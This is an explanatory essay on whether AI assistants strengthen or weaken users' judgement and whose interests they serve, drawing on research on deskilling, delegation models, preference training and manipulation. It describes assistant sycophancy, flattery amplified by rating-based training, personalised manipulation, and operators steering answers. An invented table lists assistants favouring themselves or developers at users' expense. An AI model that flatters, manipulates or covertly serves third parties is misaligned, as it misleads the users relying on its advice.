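# Do AI assistants strengthen or weaken human judgement, and whom do they serve?

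## What is being asked and how AI assistants work

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions, gives advice, writes text or carries out tasks at a person's request. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce new text. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. People use them to look things up, draft letters, and ask about health, money, work and love. People disagree about whether this help makes users' own judgement better or worse, and about whether an assistant serves its user, the company that built it, or someone who pays that company.

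OpenAI said at a press briefing on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users across consumer and business plans, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which draws on Business Insider. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to company disclosures listed in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* says the company's products also reach 2.5 million businesses. Google claims a billion monthly users for Gemini, and Meta claimed more than a billion users for Meta AI in autumn 2025, according to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, which cautions that monthly and weekly counts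 are not comparable. Use also varies widely by region. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### One case, two questions

People ask AI assistants for personal advice, such as whether to leave a job. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal questions, opens with almost exactly that question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives, and 26% of that group asked about work and careers. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites a finding by Luettgau and colleagues that after 20-minute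 conversations with an AI, people said they had followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships.

Suppose the assistant sends the woman a page of considerations and recommends that she leave her job. This may help her judgement if she had forgotten about her notice period and pension and now takes them into account. But perhaps she would have worked all this out herself during a week of worrying, and skipping that week will make her slightly less able to do so next time.

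Whose interests shaped the reply is a separate question. The assistant may have agreed with her because leaving was the best course on the facts she gave, or because agreement pleases people. Anthropic uses this case as an example of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the example, the user intends to quit tomorrow without a plan, and the model replies that this "sounds like the right call". The reply may also have served a business, if the woman was typing into a recruitment website that earns a fee whenever a user applies for a job.

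Whether an assistant strengthens a user's judgement is a separate question from whom it serves. A worker might have an assistant designed purely for her good that answers every question about work promptly and well. She asks it about the job, then about the wording of an email to her manager, then about whether her manager was unfair. A year later she settles nothing at work without it, and she may have become a worse judge of her own affairs. A recruitment site has an obvious motive to encourage her to look for another job, but it may also have excellent salary data, and its advice is right if her employer underpays her badly. If the site explains how to compare two offers, she may even become better at deciding. So a finding that users lose skill is weak evidence of whom an assistant serves, and proof of a commercial motive does not show that the advice was bad.

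The two questions are connected in one respect. A person who has stopped checking an adviser is easier for that adviser to steer, so whom the adviser serves matters more when people depend on it. Cheng and colleagues likewise argue that, across a whole society, if many people defer to the same few systems on personal matters, the companies behind them gain disproportionate influence over what people value.

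### Judgement and how studies measure it

Judgement means forming beliefs, weighing what matters and deciding what to do. It includes knowing when one does not know. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study with lead authors at Anthropic, uses nearly the same three-part division. It defines a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions are out of line with her values. The woman with the job could go wrong in any of these ways. She could believe a false claim about the job market. She could pick up from the conversation the view that advancement matters more than time with her children, though she has never thought so herself. Or she could see the facts and her own wishes clearly, but send a resignation letter, hastily drafted by the assistant, that insults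 colleagues she wanted to keep as friends.

This definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities. It counts the woman who sends the wrong letter as disempowered, even though she could have written a better one. Deskilling (losing an ability through disuse) does not count as harm by itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They count a lost skill as disempowering only when a person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what she cares about or to act on it. They say much the same of deference, which children owe to parents and adults sometimes choose. Much of the disagreement about AI and judgement is about which skills people need for these purposes. Few people would mind losing the ability to format a spreadsheet, but more would mind losing the ability to work out whether their manager was unfair.

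How much a person hands over to an assistant also depends on how she asks. Cheng and colleagues sort personal questions by how much of the judgement they hand over. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" treats the assistant as an evaluator, while someone who asks what to consider in deciding whether the criticism was fair still makes the judgement herself. Similarly, an assistant can choose a course of action or lay out several, and it can write a message from scratch or tidy a draft that already contains what the user wants to say.

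Researchers who test the effect on judgement mostly measure three things:

- Assisted performance is how well a person does while the AI is available.
- Unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it, usually after a period of use.
- The match between confidence and accuracy is good when, for example, someone who claims to be 80% sure turns out, over many answers, to be right about 80% of the time.

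A person can get better at a task with an assistant while getting worse at doing it alone. The invented figures below describe a woman whose job is to find the one faulty clause in a contract. She takes a test in January, when she first gets the assistant, and again in July, after using it daily. Each time, she checks 20 contracts with the assistant and another 20 without it.

| Invented figures, out of 20 | January | July |
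|---|---|---|
| Faulty clauses found with the assistant | 16 | 18 |
| Faulty clauses found without it | 12 | 9 |
| Faulty clauses she believes she found without it | 13 | 14 |

A study could correctly find that she had improved if it tested her only with the assistant, or that she had declined if it tested her only without it. She has also become more overconfident about her solo work, which she overrated by one contract in January and by five in July.

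If she had never used the assistant and had stayed at her January level, she would find 60% of the faults. Now she finds 90% with it and 45% without it. If she has to read a share *p* of her contracts alone, her overall rate is 0.9 × (1 − *p*) + 0.45 × *p*, so she is better off than before unless she reads at least two thirds of them alone. This calculation assumes that her 90% rate with the assistant is fixed, but some of it may depend on her catching the assistant's mistakes, and the skill she uses to do that is fading. When she misses a mistake, the result is overreliance, which means following wrong AI advice where her own thinking or a check would have done better. Because she believes she is still good at the work, she sees no reason to practise. A real study would also need a comparison group without the assistant, since people's skills can decline for other reasons.

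All three measures need a known correct answer, and the question about leaving a job has none. Cheng and colleagues instead look at how far people involve AI in reaching a decision, and they acknowledge that they do not directly measure the harms that worry them. Their method can show that someone asked for a verdict, but not that she would have decided better without one.

### How a company makes an assistant, and who can shape its answers

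The making of an assistant has several stages, and different people can influence the answer at each.

The company first trains the model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of writing, and sometimes of images and other media. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including career advice, in the style of the many people who wrote similar passages, but it does not yet work well as an assistant.

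Next, people compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will rate higher. In the usual design, this model gives each answer a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that the preference model predicts people will approve of, but what people approve of in the moment can differ from what is good for them.

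Companies also write rules of conduct, which they call constitutions or model specifications. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial examples generated from such documents, while human feedback remains central. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude was more sycophantic when users pushed back, so its researchers built artificial conversations about relationships around the ways people do this. Claude produced two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic on relationship questions as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not attribute the whole drop to the new training data, because many things change between one model and the next. The procedure also gives the company a great deal of control, since it writes the rules and its own model grades the answers.

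Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in what AI systems can do increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

Models also receive instructions after training. A business that builds a product on another company's model is called an operator, and it gives the model standing instructions that precede every conversation and that users normally do not see. The recruitment site could use them to set a polite tone, keep the assistant off medical questions, or have it mention the site's own vacancies first. When people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, the company that trained the model writes these instructions.

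Many assistants also have a memory, which stores details about the user from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model along with the new question. If the woman asked about a mortgage in March, the assistant can bring it up when she talks of resigning in May. This improves the advice, but it also gives an assistant that flatters users or sells to them more information to use. *Tailored to you* follows the effects of this personalisation over time.

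So when she asks about her job, the model receives her question, stored notes about her, and standing instructions, but she wrote only the question. A principal is a party on whose behalf an assistant acts or whose instructions it follows. She is one, and the developer and the operator may be others. One reason their interests could differ is money. On OpenAI's December figures, only about one ChatGPT user in twelve pays, so the money to serve the rest has to come from somewhere else, possibly advertising.

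Assistants are also becoming able to do more for their principals. OpenAI's "dots", agents introduced in September 2026, run continuously and act without a prompt. Mediasat reports that they monitor connected email and calendars for changes the user may have missed, browse websites on a remote computer and, with permission, sign in to the user's accounts. They can also pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment. Such an agent could show the woman a recruiter's email before she had thought of leaving.

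### Kinds of evidence

Company documents and laws show what a firm has promised, how it earns its money and what it must do, but they are a poor guide to how its assistant behaves. Controlled experiments, in which researchers randomly assign who gets the assistant, provide the best evidence of cause. Most are short, however, and the developer has often replaced the model by the time they are published, which is part of why Bengio and colleagues call evidence on AI risks slow to emerge. Conversation logs record what people really ask, on a larger scale than any laboratory study could, but not what happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic concedes that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. Work and school records cover longer periods and outcomes that people care about, such as output and grades, though people who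 take up an assistant may have differed from the rest to begin with. Surveys and interviews are good evidence of reasons and feelings but weaker evidence of behaviour. When Cheng and colleagues compared 52 people's accounts of their AI use with their actual chat histories, only 12 had correctly named the role they gave the AI most often. An incident in a deployed assistant proves that something can happen but provides almost no evidence of how often it does.

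## Arguments about whether an aid to thinking strengthens or weakens judgement

People argued about aids to thinking long before there were computers, and much of the argument is about the effort an aid saves. Some expect aids to strengthen judgement because people will spend the saved effort on harder questions, while others expect aids to weaken it because people learn to judge by making that effort.

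### The case for strengthening

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, reports that in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did in the hours he regarded as devoted to work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six sets of measurements of how noise affects the understanding of speech, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he chose what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would take.

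He proposed that computers should search, calculate, plot and simulate, while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results. People would then have more time for judgement and could take on questions that had been too laborious. He also wanted computers to help people work out what their question was, by exposing flaws in their reasoning as they went. This second use is closer to how people use AI assistants now.

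This is weak evidence, since Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also assumed that the clerical hours taught him nothing, but he may have been able to read the finished graph in seconds because he had plotted so many by hand.

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made a broader argument in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He held that a person's ability to deal with a complex problem depends on language, tools, methods and training together, so a new tool helps mainly by making new methods practical. To show how a worse tool limits people, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. People who had only such pencils would write little, and would probably think differently as a result. By contrast, a writer who can easily move paragraphs may try five orders for an argument where she once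 tried one. On Engelbart's account, a person who gets a new tool but no new methods or training has only part of what she needs.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is literally part of Otto's memory, as long as he reliably has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing someone else after removing part of her brain, and a person who gets worse at working without an aid has not necessarily become a worse thinker.

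AI assistants do not fit this theory well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that Otto does not check his notebook, whereas people ought to check a language model's answers. A model used properly therefore fails the condition of automatic trust, and the paper concludes that people consult it as they would an adviser. Clark is more hopeful. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he has argued that AI systems can in principle become part of a person's thinking, though people must choose carefully which mental processes they let AI replace. But unlike Otto, who wrote his own notebook, people who use an assistant did not write its answers.

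### The case for weakening

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a god who offers writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king objects that people will stop exercising their memories because they can rely on written marks, and that readers will seem to know a great deal while mostly knowing nothing. The second objection is about people's confidence, and it could be true even if their memories didn't weaken. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found a related effect in which tasks can feel shorter with AI because they take less effort.

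Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using something outside the head to reduce the mental demands of a task. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out the theory in a 2016 review, *Cognitive Offloading*. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, offloading improves performance at the time but reduces unaided memory and skill for whatever was offloaded. People decide whether to offload partly by estimating how well they would do alone, and these estimates are often wrong. Someone who underrates her own memory writes down things she would have remembered, and so gets less practice at remembering.

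How much this matters depends on what she hands over. *Doom Researching* distinguishes offloading that assists thought, offloading that replaces part of it, and offloading that disrupts it by taking over the choice of what to think about. If the woman who may leave her job asks an assistant for the legal notice period, she loses nothing worth keeping. If she has it summarise her contract, she loses some practice at reading contracts. If she asks it what she ought to care about in a job, she gives up much of the decision itself.

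The best-known experimental support for the theory of offloading has not held up well. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later, a result known as the Google effect. Other researchers, including the Social Sciences Replication Project in 2018, have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of this work. Margondai and colleagues cite it only as history, which seems right. The theory does not depend on this work, and the work does not prove that search engines have damaged memory.

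Other evidence on older technology points the opposite way. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Part of this association may exist because people whose memory is failing give up technology such as email. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyday technology greatly harms older minds. Two reviews of calculator use, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that pupils who used calculators became better at arithmetic operations and problem solving.

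Margondai and colleagues, who report all of this, suggest that generative AI could be different because it can compose thoughts for people. People used notebooks and calculators for storage and calculation but still had to do the composing themselves. They call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. I would give it more weight only for tasks where people find out what they think by writing, as they often do with a difficult letter.

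### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the most influential argument about skill and automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and other automated systems. She points out that engineers automate what they know how to automate, which is mostly routine work, and leave the operator to watch the process she used to run. The operator then gets less practice and has a weaker grasp of what the process is doing at any moment. But the machine still fails sometimes, usually in conditions its designers did not foresee, and the operator has to take over, handling harder cases than before with less skill.

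Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness degrade, so she is least prepared when it matters most. Skills can also be lost between generations, because the first operators of an automated plant learned the work by hand, but their successors may never have done so.

Licklider's partnership has this weakness. He left people to handle very rare situations and to step in where the computer had no suitable routine, but he did not ask how they would stay in practice. Yet he had already seen something similar in the large military and information systems of the 1950s, where the people who remained mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He saw those systems as failed attempts at full automation and hoped a real partnership would be different.

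Even if Bainbridge is right, automation may raise the overall success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 cases in 100 are routine and five are hard. A practised person working alone gets 95% of the routine cases and 80% of the hard ones right, or about 94% overall. A machine then takes over the routine cases and gets 99% of them right, while the person, now out of practice, gets only 40% of the hard ones right. The total rises to about 96%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious mistakes in the hard cases are, so it probably is one in a mailroom but may well not be in a cockpit.

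### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

An obvious reply is that people can do without a skill if they will always have the tool. Satellite navigation is the usual example. According to Margondai and colleagues, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) found that habitual users had worse spatial memory, and that it declined more steeply over three years. But most drivers still get where they are going, and many would accept the trade.

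The reply works for navigation partly because mistakes are easy to see. A driver whose satnav takes her to the wrong village finds out when she arrives, even if she has no skill at route-finding. After a few hundred trips she also has a good idea of how often the device is wrong. In the same way, people can sensibly trust a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology, because they can compare the forecasts with the weather.

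It works much less well when nobody announces the right answer. If an assistant tells a woman that her manager treated her unfairly, she can check this mainly against her own sense of fairness, which she has stopped exercising. She could ask a friend, but she has to suspect a mistake before she bothers. The assistant's tone will not help her much in spotting one. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models' stated confidence was mostly 80% to 100%, whether or not their answers were right. Mitchell and colleagues cite other studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as signs of accuracy.

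Evidence from aviation lends some support to this counter-reply. According to research from 2014 that Margondai and colleagues describe, cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Pilots need these skills to know when to stop trusting the automation.

The effect on judgement also depends on the kind of tool. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, compares a map with a GPS device. Someone who often uses a map can rebuild it in her head, because it shows how places relate to one another, but a device that gives only the next turn leaves her little to rebuild. In his model, earlier learning protects people from losing skills only when the tool is transparent, as a map is. An AI assistant can be either kind of tool, depending on whether it explains a comparison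 or gives only the result. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies of programmers and students in which those who delegated their work entirely to AI lost understanding, while some other ways of using AI preserved learning.

### A model of skill and reliance

None of these arguments shows how years of use will affect a person's judgement. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, try to answer this with a mathematical model of someone who does many similar tasks and gets feedback on them. The model has two quantities that change over time and three that stay fixed, given here in slightly simpler notation than theirs.

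| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | The person's unaided skill, from 0 to 1 (flawless) |
| *d* | The share of tasks she delegates to the AI, from 0 to 1 |
| *a* | The AI's skill on the same scale |
| *f* | How strongly skill decays when she delegates |
| *k* | How quickly she adjusts her reliance on the AI |

Her skill changes at the rate

*s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − *f* × *d* × *s*]

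The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which is greater when she does more of the work herself and when she has more left to learn. The second represents forgetting, which increases with the share of work she delegates and the skill she has to lose. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1 and makes it change slowly near either end.

Her reliance changes at the rate

*k* × *d*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

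Here (1 − *s*)² measures how badly she does alone and (1 − *a*)² how badly the AI does. She delegates more while the AI does better than she does, and less once she does better than the AI. She responds only to current results, and the model does not assume that she is lazy or deceived.

If she always delegated the same share *d* of her tasks, her skill would settle at (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + *f* × *d*), whatever level it started at. With *f* = 2, someone who always delegates a fifth of her tasks ends up with a skill of two thirds, and someone who delegates half ends up with one third. This is ordinary rustiness, in which each level of delegation leads to a single level of skill.

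When reliance adjusts to results, there are two stable outcomes. Either a person becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or she delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. A boundary curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, and it rises with skill, so a beginner can tolerate less delegation than an expert. For example, suppose the AI has a skill of 0.5, *f* = 2, *k* = 3, and the person starts with a skill of 0.4. If she begins by delegating 30% of her tasks, her skill in the model rises to about 0.43, then falls and never recovers. If she begins by delegating 10%, her skill passes the AI's and keeps rising. In both cases, she would appear to be learning for the first few weeks or months.

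Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a better AI moves the boundary down, so more people end up dependent on it. They further prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse than if she had never used it, though she may do better at first. This gap later shrinks to nothing in the high-skill outcome but remains in the low-skill outcome.

That second result depends heavily on the model's assumption that practice eventually makes everyone flawless, and therefore better than the AI. If the AI is better at a task than any amount of practice would make a person, delegating everything may give the best results for as long as the AI is available. The model is more worrying for work that people can learn to do better than the AI, and for tasks they must sometimes do without it.

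The total collapse of skill also results from how the models are set up. When Huang and Vishnoi let the person learn something from the AI's answers, the low outcome rises from zero to a fraction of the AI's skill, though both outcomes remain in the versions they examined. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) concludes that skill near zero cannot recover even if the AI disappears, because it assumes that people learn in proportion to the skill they already have. Yet adults do learn new languages starting from nothing. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI help lowers long-run skill because the model treats help and effort as perfect substitutes. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) allow AI to strengthen or weaken both reasoning and knowledge, so they find improvement in some versions and decline in others. They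 describe irreversible decline as a hypothesis.

A model of whole populations gives a more mixed picture. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) assume that people copy whichever way of working seems to work best, and that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. A society can then get stuck with high AI use and low skill only if the loss of skill outweighs this loss of value. In the simplest version, with one set of parameter values, the benefit of AI has to rise to about 0.93 before most people adopt it, and then fall to about 0.33 before they give it up. In a version where each person has her own skill, and skills adjust about as fast as habits of use, these thresholds are much closer, at 0.96 and 0.79, because people who keep working without AI stay good at it and have less reason to switch. But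 the population can then divide into a highly skilled group and one that depends on AI.

In these models, sensible short-term choices can lead to lasting dependence. Nobody has fitted the models to long records of real users, so they do not show whether this is happening. Huang and Vishnoi describe how to collect the data, by recording which tasks people delegate and occasionally testing them without the AI. They also suggest remedies, such as making delegation slightly harder or limiting reliance while people are still learning.

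### When the assistant does the work and the person reviews it

Huang and Vishnoi treat each task as either the person's or the AI's. With agents, which carry out many steps on their own, the person's role is often in between. She sets the task, approves some of the steps and reviews the result. On Licklider's view this should suit her well, because he wanted people to keep the work of evaluation. A careful reviewer may even see more cases in a week than she could have worked through herself in a month.

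Mitchell and colleagues argue that people usually don't review an agent's work well. An agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also tend to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. One study they cite found that developers were "cognitively distant" from code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find.

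This is Bainbridge's problem made harder, because her operator had to take over when something visibly went wrong, whereas a reviewer often has to discover the fault first. A user may notice if an agent books a flight for the wrong date, but if it leaves a better flight off the list, she will approve an acceptable booking and never know. Confirming each payment, as OpenAI's dots require, protects her much better against the wrong booking than against the missing option.

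Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which careless approvals could enter the human feedback used to train later agents and teach them that poor work is acceptable. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation or from users' own accounts, so it remains uncertain how quickly reviewing wears down a reviewer.

They recommend that developers build in pauses at important points, and that employers rotate reviewers and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that uses an improving AI. In the model, the worker is less productive than the AI when the AI works, so each hour she spends on close review or hands-on work lowers output now. That practice maintains the skill she will need when the AI fails, but by then she may be working for someone else. Her current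 employer therefore has a reason to give her less practice than she needs to stay skilled.

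## Arguments about whom an assistant serves

Parties other than an employer may also want something from an assistant that its user does not. Suppose the woman who is thinking of leaving her job asks the assistant on a recruitment site for advice. She wants to decide well. The company that runs the site (the operator) wants her to apply for something, and a company that advertises there wants her to apply to it. The developer that supplies the model wants to keep the operator as a customer. Other people have interests too. For instance, another applicant doesn't want to lose a job to someone whose CV is untrue. Often they all gain, because a good match pleases the woman, the operator and her new employer.

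In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling consider conflicts between the interests of four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms users or society and benefits nobody. The examples below are invented.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
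|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It talks her into taking any job at all, because that goal is easier to fulfil |
| Assistant | Society | It gets her to post false reviews of employers to further its own goal |
| User | Society | It invents qualifications for her CV, and a better candidate loses the job |
| Developer | User | It keeps her talking about her manager for weeks because long conversations earn money |
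| Developer | Society | The developer skips safety tests, and strangers bear the risk |
| Society | User | It won't discuss jobs abroad because the government wants skilled workers to stay |
| Nobody | User | It gets her notice period wrong, and she loses a month's pay |
| Nobody | Society | It gives worse salary advice to people with foreign names |

This scheme leaves out the operator and the advertiser, though either can gain at the user's expense, as the developer can. Gabriel and Keeling do not count it as an ethical failure if the user gains at the developer's expense. If strong privacy protections deprive a company of valuable data, for example, that is a commercial problem. They also want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal" to users, since other people have claims as well.

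Much depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and Keeling would use principles drawn from fair public deliberation to decide what is proportionate. They note that, at present, developers often decide privately which principles to use in training.

They list deskilling among the harms that benefit nobody, yet they also warn that companies may cultivate dependence to keep users from moving to a rival. If the woman can no longer write a job application by herself, she has a reason to keep paying for an assistant that can. The developer then profits from her loss, though she loses no more than if nobody had benefited.

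### Three ways to shape an answer

Someone other than the user can shape an answer through the training objective, the standing instructions, or what the assistant knows about her.

The developer sets the training objective, which affects every product built on the model and can have effects that nobody planned. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that flattery arises wherever companies train on human ratings, whatever their business model. A company that makes its money from users' attention has a further reason to encourage flattery. The raters also have some influence, and Gabriel and Keeling note that raters may be quite unlike the people who later use the assistant.

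Standing instructions are easier to change and more precise. The recruitment site could, in an afternoon, instruct the assistant never to mention vacancies on rival sites. The woman would see five good jobs and could not tell that a sixth was missing.

An assistant that knows its user can tell which kind of influence will work on her. If it has stored her remark that she is falling behind her friends, it could use this to suggest work she would enjoy, or to make staying in her current job sound like failure. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how companies can learn a person's particular fears and hopes from her digital traces, as well as the biases she shares with everyone else. It cites a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it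 had never used this to target advertisements.

Personalised influence is probably the hardest of these to detect from outside. A researcher can look for an operator's influence by putting the same question to one model in two products and comparing the answers. But a difference between the answers two users get proves little, because a good adviser also gives different people different answers.

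### Why approval is an imperfect guide to interest

Companies train assistants largely on people's approval, which is often good evidence that an answer helped. A user can tell at once whether a letter says what she meant. But raters compare answers within minutes, while the consequences of advice about a job may take months to appear, and a user whose skills fade may never notice.

Suppose the woman says she will resign tomorrow. In answer A the assistant calls this brave, and in answer B it asks how long her savings would last. Suppose also, using invented figures, that raters prefer A 60% of the time, but that a year later 30 in 100 people who received A regret what they decided, compared with 10 in 100 who received B. The preference model learns only from the ratings, which don't include the later regret. A million more ratings would not help, because they would only measure more exactly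 how often raters prefer A.

Training can also exaggerate the raters' preference. In a common method, the company rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If the assistant used to give A and B equally often, in theory the odds of A after training are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/*β*, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. The raters' odds here are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With *β* = 0.2, the new odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the assistant gives A about 88% of the time. A slight preference for flattery among raters could therefore make an assistant flatter users quite consistently.

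Companies can correct for some of this by writing rules against flattery or by asking people later whether the advice was good. But later approval can also mislead, because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, which is one of several problems with preferences that Gabriel and Keeling list. Someone whose assistant has praised her for a year may come to expect praise, and may still approve of it on reflection.

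A company that trains an assistant on users' approval is not necessarily disloyal to them. Lange sees no conflict in training on signals that track real benefit to users. Relying on their satisfaction, which tracks benefit imperfectly, is first a question of competence. It can become a question of loyalty if the company knows the measure fails but doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement, meaning users' time and return visits. Measures tied to user retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. To judge a company's loyalty, outsiders would need to know what it measured and why it acted, which they cannot learn from the assistant's answers.

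### Persuasion and manipulation

Good advice also influences people, so influence alone does not show that an assistant is disloyal. Susser and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which offers reasons a person can evaluate, from coercion, which restricts her options until only one is sensible. She usually knows when either is happening, but not when she is being manipulated. They define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Influence is hidden if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it.

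If the recruitment assistant tells the woman that similar jobs pay 12% more and says where the figure comes from, it is persuading her, because she can check the figure and decide how much she cares about pay. It is manipulating her if it uses her worry about her friends and keeps telling her stories about people who stayed too long in their jobs, without revealing why it chose those stories. This is manipulation even if every story is true. Susser and colleagues treat deception as only one form of manipulation, since a manipulator can also play on desires or use a bias such as the tendency to follow the crowd.

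They apply the same test to nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice. A nutrition label openly helps people decide. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though the benefit may justify it.

Requiring intention makes the definition of manipulation hard to apply to AI, because an assistant may learn to praise people from the ratings it receives, without anyone planning to exploit their vanity. A broader definition suits assistants better. It defines manipulation as influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or hiding its purpose, rather than by giving reasons openly. This covers both unplanned flattery and deliberate sales techniques, and it leaves open who is to blame.

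Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If so, evidence that an assistant manipulated someone into one purchase would not show that her general judgement had got worse.

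### The intention economy

Chaudhary and Penn, who work on the ethics of AI at Cambridge, argue that companies may come to trade in people's plans. People tell an assistant what they mean to do, and how they say it reveals more. A language model can use this to infer what they are likely to want, perhaps before they have made up their minds. The company could then sell that forecast in real time, through bidding networks, to businesses that want to influence the outcome. The assistant would steer the conversation toward that outcome in a way tailored to the user. The University of Cambridge gives the example of an assistant that recalls that a user feels overworked and offers to book a cinema ticket.

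People already tell assistants their plans, and models can infer a good deal from them. The market in half-formed intentions and the steering of users on a buyer's behalf are forecasts. Chaudhary and Penn call the intention economy an "aspiration" of the industry at present. The early signs they list include OpenAI's 2023 request for data that expresses human intention, a dataset on recognising intent that Meta released in 2021, and software from Apple in 2024 that predicts what a user may do next so that Siri can suggest it.

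These signs are weak evidence for the forecast, because an assistant has to work out what people intend in order to help them. Part of the idea is also old, since search engines have long auctioned advertising space beside queries such as "flights to Rome". The new part would be that a buyer could reach the woman through the adviser she had asked for help, before she had decided anything. To establish this, someone would have to show that the payment changed the answer or that the company sold what it had inferred about her, since an advertisement can appear next to an answer without either happening.

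### Can users protect themselves by switching?

One reply to all these worries is that users can leave. Rival assistants are easy to find, many are free to try, and a company known for slanted advice would lose customers. Competition protects people fairly well when mistakes are easy to see, as they are with satellite navigation.

Advice about leaving a job is different, because the woman never learns how the other choice would have gone. Economists call a service a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest assistant leads 80 users in 100 to a decision they are content with, and a slanted one leads 72. She would need the results of about 440 decisions with each assistant to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. The company could find the difference with one large survey.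 Independent testers could also look for it, much as consumer organisations test cars, and competition would work better if they published their results.

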